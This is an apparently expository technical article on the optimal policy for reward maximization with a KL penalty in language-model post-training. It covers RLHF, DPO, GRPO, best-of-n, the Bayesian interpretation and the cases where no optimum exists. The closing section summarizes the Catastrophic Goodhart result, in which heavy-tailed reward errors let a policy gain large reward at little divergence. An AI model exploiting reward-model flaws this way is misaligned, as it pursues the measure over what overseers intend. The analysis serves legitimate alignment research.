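# Optimal policies for reward with a KL penalty: when they exist and what they predict about RLHF, DPO and best-of-n

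## The objective: reward minus a penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers make a modern language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the network to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. Much of post-training is optimization. Developers choose a reward, which is a score for responses, and an algorithm changes the model so that its responses score higher on average. Many methods also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model.

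The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Under fairly mild conditions, the best compromise between reward and penalty is exactly the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This formula does not depend on the training method, so it could serve as a general theory of what tuned models will do. But even if the formula is correct, whether it describes real models depends on several conditions that training may not meet.

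### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A policy assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives scores and adjusts. A language model is a policy in this sense, and generating a response means sampling from it (*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, 2026). The model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

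The reward r(x, y) is usually a single number for the whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the setting is also simpler than ordinary reinforcement learning because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's previous response. The basic setting therefore has one action, the response, and one score for it.

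The penalty measures how far the trained policy departs from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref. The reference policy is usually the model from before this stage of training.

KL(q || p) is the average, over responses drawn from q, of log q(y)/p(y). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 80% and B 20%, and a new policy q gives each of them 50%. Then

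KL(q || π_ref) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.5 × (−0.470) + 0.5 × 0.916 ≈ 0.223 nats.

Swapping the arguments changes the divergence to 0.193 nats, because the average then runs over responses from the reference policy. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), about 1.61 nats, from the reference. In general, a policy that puts all its probability on one response has a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of that response's reference probability. If the reference model would write the response once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

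The penalty is infinite if a policy gives positive probability to a response that π_ref gives zero probability. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this to restrict the search for the best policy to the support of π_ref, the set of responses to which π_ref gives positive probability. This rules out very little for ordinary language models, which typically give every sequence of tokens positive probability.

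### The objective and the penalty weight

For a given prompt, the objective is

J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q || π_ref),

where E_q[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from q, and β, the penalty weight, is a positive number. Training averages this quantity over many prompts. If the distribution for each prompt can vary freely, though, maximizing the average comes to the same thing as maximizing J for every prompt separately, and x can drop out of the notation.

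β is a price: it says how much reward one nat of divergence costs. In the example with two responses, let B earn a reward of 1 and A earn 0. The value of J for three candidate policies, and the best share of B among all policies, then depend on β as follows.

| β | J at the reference (20% B) | J at 50% B | J at 100% B | Best share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | −1.73 | −15.09 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.61 | 40% |
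| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 99.98% |

A large β keeps the best policy close to the reference, even though B is clearly the better answer, while with a small β the reward determines the policy almost entirely. Whether β is large or small depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying both r and β by ten leaves the ranking of policies under J unchanged.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to language models with rewards learned from human judgments. They scaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone. The continuations ran to about 24 tokens,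 so small shifts of roughly 0.4 nats per token add up to 10 nats over the whole response. At 0.4 nats per token, the tuned model gives the tokens it writes about 1.5 times the probability that the reference would, as a geometric average.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalizing departures from the reference model. The penalty encourages variety and keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is still valid. In the fiction task, it was also part of the task's definition, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

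Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty does more than guard against a faulty reward, because maximizing even a perfect reward alone would destroy the model's diversity. If one response scores highest, the policy with the greatest expected reward writes that response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explores every possible response. The argument seems right about the objective, but it doesn't determine how much diversity a given β preserves.

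### Three ways to use a reward or a set of comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. They sample pairs of responses from it and ask labelers which response in each pair they prefer. They then use those choices to fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise that number under a KL penalty, with the fine-tuned model as π_ref.

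The step from choices to numbers needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 1 means that labelers choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only gaps enter the formula, so comparisons cannot settle the absolute level of the reward for a prompt. This does no harm to the objective, since adding a constant to every reward raises J equally for every policy.

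In the reinforcement learning phase, a response y from the current policy π receives r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The average of this quantity over responses from π is J(π). The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so implementations usually subtract the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

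Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this phase. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to reuse each batch of samples for several updates without taking destructively large steps. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. A second network, the value model, usually supplies the expectation. PPO also clips the ratio so that moving it beyond, say, 20% in the favored direction brings no further gain. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the batch, but many small steps can still take it far from π_ref, and only the β term penalizes that total distance.

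Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO, but it adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 for the penalty.

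GRPO has become common in training with verifiable rewards, where a checker replaces the reward model and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The checker might compare a final number with the known solution or run a program against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Such rewards have also changed how people use the KL penalty. Lambert observes that many reasoning-oriented versions of RLHF code turn it off, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works from 2025 that report better performance with β = 0.

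Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same human comparisons and adjust the policy itself to reduce

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l the one that the labeler rejected. This is the loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) standing in for the reward. Minimizing it widens the gap between the two log-ratios, most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. The algorithm draws no new samples from the policy while it trains, so it is much closer to ordinary supervised learning than PPO is.

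Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π_ref, scores each with the reward, and returns the one with the highest score. It changes no weights, but it still defines a policy because it gives each response some probability of being returned. In the example with two responses, best-of-4 returns B whenever B appears at least once in four draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The number of samples, rather than β, controls how far the resulting policy is from the reference, and that policy need not maximize J for any β.

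### The best policy and the trained policy

J assigns a value to every distribution over responses. The distribution that maximizes J depends only on the reward, the reference policy and β, not on network size, learning rate, batch size or the choice between PPO and GRPO. Training adjusts a finite set of weights in small steps using noisy samples, and the distribution it produces may match the maximizing one, come close to it or differ greatly from it.

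Korbak and colleagues put the same distinction in statistical terms. Developers first define a target distribution that expresses the behavior they want, and then approximate it. The target may be bad, for example because the reward misses something people care about, or a good target may be poorly approximated. It is hard to act on a complaint about a tuned model without knowing which of these happened, because a better optimizer only makes matters worse when the target is the problem.

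Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference model, so they began adjusting β during training. The optimal policy has only one divergence, so if all of those runs used the same reward, they cannot all have reached that policy.

To predict a trained model from the optimal policy, one needs five premises. The sections below test each of them.

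1. An optimum exists. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard result that J has a maximizer whenever β is positive and the reward has an upper bound. Without the penalty even a bounded reward is not enough: if rewards creep towards a ceiling that no response attains, every policy has a better one above it.

2. The optimum is unique. Otherwise the objective leaves open which of several policies to expect. With a verifiable reward and β = 0, as Dymetman stresses, a policy that repeats one correct answer forever scores the same as a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. Any positive β breaks the tie.

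3. The algorithm optimizes this objective. A run with no KL term does not. Nor, strictly, does the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, so that the penalty measures distance from a moving point. DPO and best-of-n do not maximize J directly, and any claim that they arrive at its optimum needs an argument of its own.

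4. The model can represent the optimum. The maximum of J runs over all distributions, while a network of a given size can express only some of them. If the optimal policy is not among those, the most that training can deliver is the best policy within reach, which may have rather different properties.

5. Training gets there. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence and compared their PPO runs with it. After two million sampled continuations, the amount they used in their main experiments, a significant gap remained. Longer training closed most of it.

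## The optimal policy in closed form and why it is unique

Suppose the reward for a prompt has an upper bound, as it does whenever a checker gives 0 or 1. Then J has exactly one maximizer, the tilted distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The proof uses a few lines of algebra and one fact about KL divergence, but no calculus. It also gives the exact value of J for every other policy.

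Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.700, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to Z = 1.983, and dividing by Z gives an optimal policy of about (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). At β = 0.5 the exponentials grow to 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the optimal policy is about (0.092, 0.193, 0.715).

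### The derivation

Let M be an upper bound on the reward. Then exp(r/β) never exceeds exp(M/β), so its average Z is finite. It is also positive, so π* is a proper probability distribution. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Now take any policy q and put this expression for r into the objective:

J(q) = E_q[r] − β E_q[log(q/π_ref)]

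= β log Z + β E_q[log(π*/π_ref)] − β E_q[log(q/π_ref)]

= β log Z − β E_q[log(q/π*)]

= β log Z − β KL(q || π*).

The reference policy cancels in the step to the third line. If a policy q has an infinite divergence from π_ref or an average reward of minus infinity, then J is minus infinity and KL(q || π*) is infinite, so the last line still holds.

It remains to show that a KL divergence is never negative. For every positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/q(y) and averaging over q gives

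−KL(q || π*) = E_q[log(π*/q)] ≤ E_q[π*/q] − 1 ≤ 0,

and the two ends are equal only if q and π* are the same distribution.

An optimum exists because π* reaches the maximum value of J, β log Z. It is unique because any other policy q falls short of that value by exactly β KL(q || π*), which is positive. For bounded rewards, this establishes the first two of the five premises.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and several classical theorems from one such identity and the fact that KL is never negative. The derivation requires only that Z be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues, 2022) proves existence and uniqueness in a more general setting, with losses in place of rewards (M − r is a nonnegative loss) and outcomes that may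 be continuous. The argument does not require the responses to be text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective and optimum for generators of images, language and protein structures.

### Checking the shortfall

At β = 1, the best value in the example is ln 1.983, or 0.684. Computing J from its definition gives the same value. The optimal policy earns an average reward of 1.0196 and its divergence from the reference is 0.3352 nats, so J = 1.0196 − 0.3352 = 0.6844.

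The reference policy pays no penalty and earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, so it falls short by 0.284. The identity says that this should equal its divergence from π*:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.353) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.274) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.373) ≈ 0.479 − 0.063 − 0.132 = 0.284.

A policy that always answers C earns the highest possible reward, 2, but its KL penalty is ln 10 ≈ 2.303. Its value is therefore −0.303, which is worse than the reference model's. It falls short of the optimal value by 0.987, which again equals its KL divergence from π*, ln(1/0.3727).

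Since β log Z doesn't depend on q, raising J is the same as lowering KL(q || π*). So when the network can't represent π* exactly, the best policies it can represent are those with the smallest KL(q || π*). There may be more than one, because the uniqueness proof covers a search over all distributions, not a search over one network's weights. When the network can represent π*, the optimal behavior is unique, but many settings of the weights may produce it.

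The identity also limits how far a near-optimal policy can diverge from π*. If a policy's J is within 0.01 of the best, its divergence from π* is at most 0.01 nats when β = 1 and at most 0.1 nats when β = 0.1. So when the penalty is weak, a policy can score almost as well as π* and still behave rather differently.

One can also approximate π* without reinforcement learning. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the reference model's own log-probability for the response as the reward. Tilting by this reward raises every reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β, before normalization. At β = 1 the three-response example becomes (0.907, 0.074, 0.019), so the most likely response gains probability without any outside information about quality. Tomihari and Sato draw samples that approximate this target distribution and train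 a model on them by supervised learning.

### How the optimum depends on the reward

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

log[π*(y)/π*(y′)] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] = [r(y) − r(y′)] / β.

The optimal policy changes the log-odds between two responses by exactly their difference in reward divided by β. In the example, the reference odds of C to A are 1 to 7 and the reward gap is 2. The optimum therefore multiplies those odds by e² at β = 1, giving about 1.06, and by e⁴ at β = 0.5, giving about 7.8. No other response affects these odds. Two responses with the same reward keep their reference odds at every β.

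The optimal policy can turn a mild preference into near certainty. If labelers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the reward gap is about 1, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Given a policy and a reference, one can also invert the rule to find the reward differences that would make the policy optimal. DPO is based on this step. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) describe it in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* and point out that it recovers rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

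Multiplying the rewards and β by the same number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but stretching the rewards unevenly changes it. Squaring the rewards in the example gives (0, 1, 4), which keeps the ranking the same, yet at β = 1 the optimal policy moves from (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) to (0.104, 0.081, 0.814). Best-of-n sampling would return the same responses as before because it uses only the ranking, whereas the optimal policy depends on how much better C is. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can therefore have quite different optimal policies.

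A response is more likely under π* than under π_ref exactly when its reward exceeds the best value, β log Z, because the log of π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals [r(y) − β log Z]/β. A high reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a response gains probability. At β = 1 the best value is 0.684, and the probability of B, which has a reward of 1, rises from 0.2 to 0.274. At β = 0.5 the best value is 1.017, and B's probability is only 0.193. It equals the reference value of 0.2 at β = 1/ln 7, about 0.514. As β decreases, a response with a middling reward can thus gain probability at first and then lose it.

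As long as all rewards are finite, π* gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as π_ref. Perlaza and colleagues prove this in general. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls π* the "reward-tilted reference", and the name fits because the tilt only shifts probability among responses that the reference model could already write. Some of these responses may still be very unlikely in practice. If the reference model writes a response once in a million tries and all other responses share the same reward, this one needs a reward about 13.8β higher than theirs to reach a probability of one half under π*.

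### Very large and very small penalty weights

In the three-response example, the optimum changes with β as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 | 0.446 | 0.002 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.020 | 0.335 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.623 | 1.213 | 1.017 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.000 | 2.302 | 1.770 |

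As β grows, the exponentials approach 1 and π* approaches π_ref. As β shrinks to zero, π* concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie, Perlaza and colleagues show that the limit divides the probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref. For example, if B's reward were 2, the optimum would approach (0, 2/3, 1/3) as β shrinks to zero.

If β is exactly zero, rather than approaching zero, nothing breaks the tie between B and C, so every mixture of the two is optimal.

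If there are infinitely many responses, there may be no optimal policy at β = 0. For example, if the k-th response has a reward of 1 − 1/k, moving probability to later responses always increases the expected reward. But with these same rewards, every positive β gives exactly one optimal policy.

A small β also can't give probability to a response that the reference model rules out. If we add a response D with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy gives D zero probability for every positive β. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on C.

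### A budget instead of a price

Instead of charging for divergence, developers can cap it and maximize the average reward among policies with KL(q || π_ref) ≤ Δ. When the reward is bounded, this leads to the same family of tilted distributions. Choose β so that π* has a divergence of exactly Δ. Rearranging the identity gives, for every q,

E_π*[r] − E_q[r] = β KL(q || π*) + β [Δ − KL(q || π_ref)].

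If q is within the budget, neither term on the right is negative, so the average reward of q cannot exceed that of π*, and the two are equal only if q is π*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove the same result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, using the standard conditions for constrained optimization. They add that if a policy is within the budget and its average reward is within ε of that of π*, its divergence from π* is at most ε/β.

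In the example, a budget of 0.335 nats corresponds to β = 1, and a budget of 1.213 nats to β = 0.5. The correspondence stops at ln 10, about 2.303 nats, because that budget lets a policy answer C every time and a larger one does not change the optimal policy.

With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a limit on the divergence averaged over prompts, and the optimal policy diverges more on prompts where the reference model's responses differ widely in reward. Ziegler and colleagues were in effect searching for the β that matched such a limit when they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. Yang and colleagues instead cap the divergence separately for each prompt, which generally requires a different β for each.

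Another way to stay within a KL budget is to stop training once the divergence reaches a threshold. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping early in this way. But a policy obtained by stopping at Δ nats is not necessarily the best policy at Δ nats. We can use the identity to check whether it is, because the best policy must have the same expected reward as the tilted distribution with the same divergence.

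### Where the formula came from

The formula for π* has the same form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, which physicists used long before there were language models. In statistical mechanics, a system in contact with a heat bath occupies each state with a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. π* is this distribution with minus the reward as the energy, β as the temperature, and the states weighted by π_ref. The Gibbs distribution also minimizes the free energy, which is the average energy minus temperature times entropy. J is the negative of such a free energy, with minus the KL divergence from π_ref in place of the entropy.

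Probability theorists reached the same point through the study of rare events. Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan's formula, from the 1970s, states that

log E_p[exp f] = the largest value over q of E_q[f] − KL(q || p).

Setting f = r/β and p = π_ref, and multiplying both sides by β, gives the best value β log Z.

*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) studies how to find the member of a convex set of distributions with the smallest divergence from a given distribution, much like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. If the given distribution is π_ref and the set contains all policies with an average reward of 1.020, the nearest policy is the optimum for β = 1, with a divergence of 0.335 nats. The same tilted distribution therefore has the highest J for its β, the highest reward among policies with no more divergence,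 and the smallest divergence among policies with the same average reward.

The formula entered research on decision-making through control theory. Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007 independently studied problems in which a controller is penalized for pushing a system away from its natural behavior. In Todorov's version the penalty is a KL divergence, and the optimal controller again reweights the natural behavior exponentially. Brian Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for a uniform reference. With k equally likely responses, KL(q || π_ref) is log k minus the entropy of q, so the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness. Dymetman, who traces much of this history, concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results independently.

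### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Maximizing J is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the distribution in a manageable family that has the smallest KL divergence from it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectories and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference in general.

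A likelihood can't exceed 1, so we subtract the upper bound M from the reward and use exp[(r − M)/β]. We can then sample exactly from π* by drawing a response from π_ref, keeping it with that probability, and otherwise drawing again. At β = 1, this procedure keeps A 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% and C always, or about 27% of all draws. Korbak and colleagues class such filtering with the sampling methods that produce the posterior without training a new model. The number of draws needed quickly becomes impractical when good responses are rare.

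This reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimum is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if the model were conditioned on two independent observations that the text is inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise treats the strength of the penalty as controlling the size of the update, with a strong penalty producing only a modest update.

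Rewards fit to human comparisons don't have this meaning by default. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response beats a fixed rival with probability σ(r − r_rival), not exp(r). If the rival's reward is 1, conditioning the three-response reference on a win gives (0.521, 0.277, 0.202), whereas tilting at β = 1 gives (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). The algebra of Bayes' rule holds for any reward, but only some rewards correspond to an event that the posterior conditions on.

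Korbak and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. Researchers had found that maximizing reward alone makes models repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Generative distributional control gets results comparable to those of RL with a KL penalty, but it minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* || q), which is not equivalent to maximizing a reward. Korbak and colleagues infer that both methods succeed because they approach a target distribution, not because they maximize reward. The comparison does show that maximizing reward isn't necessary. But for J itself the two descriptions are the same function, so no experiment on J could favor one over the other. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view doesn't help much in choosing settings such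 as β.

A deeper objection is that staying close to web text is only a means to other goals. If the task has a best answer, such as the shortest path through a maze, a good policy should give that answer every time. If users want ten different drafts, designers can reward variety directly, and there is no particular reason to expect web text to have the right amount of it. On this view, the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and a better reward would make it less necessary.

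The main answer to the objection is that nobody has a perfect reward. A pretrained model already contains a lot of human knowledge, so a reward that only has to correct it can be much simpler than one that has to specify good behavior from scratch. Also, someone who conditions a predictor on some fact wants to stay close to the original distribution. Both answers are reasonable, but neither follows from the mathematics, because the identity holds for any reference policy, good or bad. Among equally rewarded answers, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions at every β, so if 90% of those answers from the reference model use a stock phrase, 90% of those from the optimal policy do too.

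## When no optimal policy exists

The proof of the closed form assumed that the reward has an upper bound, but a reward model can output any real number, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't cap it. If very high rewards are not rare enough under the reference policy, J has no maximum and the first of the five premises fails.

### The condition for an optimum

J has a maximizer if Z is finite and positive and the tilted distribution has a finite average reward. (Z is zero only if every response that π_ref can write has a reward of minus infinity.)

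We can see where these requirements come from by discarding all responses that score above some number m. Let Z_m be the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref with the discarded responses counted as zero, and let q_m be the tilted distribution over the remaining responses. Their rewards have an upper bound, so the earlier algebra gives J(q_m) = β log Z_m. Z_m increases towards Z as m rises, so if Z is infinite, J has no upper limit.

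If Z is finite, the values of J for these policies come as close as we like to β log Z. By the earlier identity, no policy exceeds that value and only π* could reach it. But if π* has an infinite average reward, it also has an infinite divergence from π_ref, so J(π*) is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. J then has a finite supremum, β log Z, that no policy attains.

Very low rewards don't cause this problem. As r falls toward −∞, exp(r/β) shrinks much faster than |r| grows, so responses with very low rewards hardly affect the average reward under π*.

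Perlaza and colleagues prove that a reward with an upper bound meets the condition if the reference is a probability distribution. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) allows infinitely many responses and assumes that the reward stays between −B and B. The optimal policy then multiplies each reference probability by a factor between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β).

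### Three reward distributions that break it

Whether an optimal policy exists depends only on the distribution of rewards under π_ref, so the examples below specify that distribution rather than the responses themselves.

Suppose first that rewards under π_ref follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, so that a response scores above t with probability e^(−t). Consider policies under which rewards are again exponential but with mean μ. Their divergence from the reference is μ − 1 − ln μ, so

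J = μ − β(μ − 1 − ln μ).

At β = 2, J is 2 − μ + 2 ln μ, which peaks at μ = 2 with the value 2 ln 2, about 1.39. The policy with μ = 2 is the tilted distribution, and Z = 2. At β = 1, the terms in μ cancel and leave 1 + ln μ, which grows without bound as μ increases. With β below 1, J grows roughly in proportion to μ.

For β above 1, Z = β/(β − 1), which is also the optimal policy's average reward. It is 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01. A developer who lowers β in small steps would see this average rise sharply as β approaches 1, where no optimal policy exists. If the rewards had a mean of 5 instead of 1, this would happen as β approached 5.

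Capping the KL divergence works better here than penalizing it. With a cap of 1 nat, the optimal policy has μ ≈ 3.15, and an optimal policy also exists for every larger cap. Each of these policies corresponds to some β above 1.

Now let the reward density on r ≥ 0 be proportional to e^(−r)/(1 + r²), and set β = 1. Tilting multiplies the density by e^r, which leaves 1/(1 + r²). This has a finite total, so Z is finite (about 2.53) and J cannot exceed ln 2.53, or 0.927. But 1/(1 + r²) is the density of half a Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite mean. The policies that discard rewards above m show what happens as m grows:

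| Highest reward kept | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.71 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 2.95 | 2.03 | 0.921 |
| 1,000 | 4.40 | 3.47 | 0.927 |

At β = 1, J converges, but the policies do not. Their average reward and KL divergence both grow without limit and nearly cancel in J. An optimal policy exists for any β above 1, while J is unbounded for any β below 1.

Whether this case counts as a failure depends partly on how the reward and penalty are averaged. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) uses the same mathematics to study how badly a portfolio could do if the true distribution of market outcomes is near a best guess. Its penalized version puts the payoff and the penalty inside one average, so the two infinities cancel response by response and the tilted distribution counts as optimal whenever Z is finite. This convention is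 consistent, but a policy with infinite average reward is not a very useful prediction about a trained model.

For the third density, proportional to e^(−r)/(1 + r)³, no tilted distribution has a divergence from π_ref above 0.483 nats, which is a problem for any larger budget. At β = 1 the tilted density is 2/(1 + r)³, which has a mean of 1, so the penalized problem has an optimum, and its divergence is 0.483 nats. A larger β gives a smaller divergence, and any smaller β makes Z infinite.

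Suppose that the budget is 1 nat. For every policy q, the identity at β = 1 gives

E_q[r] = log Z + KL(q || π_ref) − KL(q || π*),

where log Z is 0.517. The average reward therefore cannot exceed 1.517. Reaching it would require q to equal π* and also to use the whole budget, but π* uses less than half of it. No policy attains the limit, though many come close. One of them follows π* almost all the time and, about once in 3,900 responses, draws from those that score above 1,000. Its average reward is within about 0.001 of the limit. Drawing less often from still higher rewards does slightly better, and there is always a higher reward to move to.

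Breuer and Csiszár prove the general result behind this example. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (2015) extends it to other divergences, including all f-divergences. It shows that an optimum either exists at every budget or exists below a critical budget and not above it. It also shows that near-optimal distributions cluster around a particular function. In the example that function is π* at β = 1, so nearly optimal policies with a budget of 1 nat look almost exactly like a policy whose KL divergence is 0.483 nats.

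| Rewards under π_ref | β with an optimum | KL budgets with an optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above | all | all |
| Normal | all | all |
| Exponential, rate 1 | above 1 | all |
| Density ∝ e^(−r)/(1 + r²) | above 1 | all |
| Density ∝ e^(−r)/(1 + r)³ | 1 and above | up to 0.483 nats |
| Heavy-tailed | none | none |

### An entropy bonus over all strings

Some objectives have no reference model and take the form E_q[r] + β H(q), where the entropy H(q) is the average of −log q(y). Perlaza and colleagues note that maximizing this is the KL-penalized problem with a counting measure as the reference, which gives every string a weight of 1. These weights sum to infinity, so they are not a probability distribution, and an upper bound on the reward no longer guarantees an optimum.

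Let every token cost c, so that a string of L tokens has a reward of −cL. No reward exceeds zero. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L strings of length L, and

Z = Σ V^L exp(−cL/β), summed over L = 0, 1, 2, …

This is a geometric series with ratio V exp(−c/β). It converges only if c is greater than β log V. Otherwise each additional token brings at least as much entropy, in units of reward, as it costs. A policy that writes L uniformly random tokens has J = L(β log V − c), so if c is below β log V, longer gibberish always scores better. (If the two are equal, spreading probability evenly over more and more lengths raises J without limit.)

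With 50,000 tokens and β = 1, the threshold is 10.82 per token. At c = 11, the optimal policy produces random strings averaging about 5 tokens. At c = 10.83, the average is 97 tokens, and at c = 10.8 no optimal policy exists. A KL penalty toward a language model avoids this because the model's probabilities over finite strings sum to at most 1.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Exponentially distributed rewards have an optimal policy when β is large enough, but rewards with heavier tails have none at any β. For example, if the probability of a reward above t falls like 1/t³, then exp(r/β) grows faster than the tail shrinks, so Z is infinite for every β.

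Breuer and Csiszár showed in 2013 that a KL budget doesn't help either. If the average of exp(tr) is infinite for every positive t, every positive budget allows unlimited expected loss, which corresponds to expected reward here. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the corresponding result for RLHF and asked what it means for the true reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

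Their construction takes a high threshold t and rescales the reference policy so that responses with reward above t have total probability c/t. These responses therefore add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log[1/P(r > t)], where P is the probability under the reference. When the reward has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

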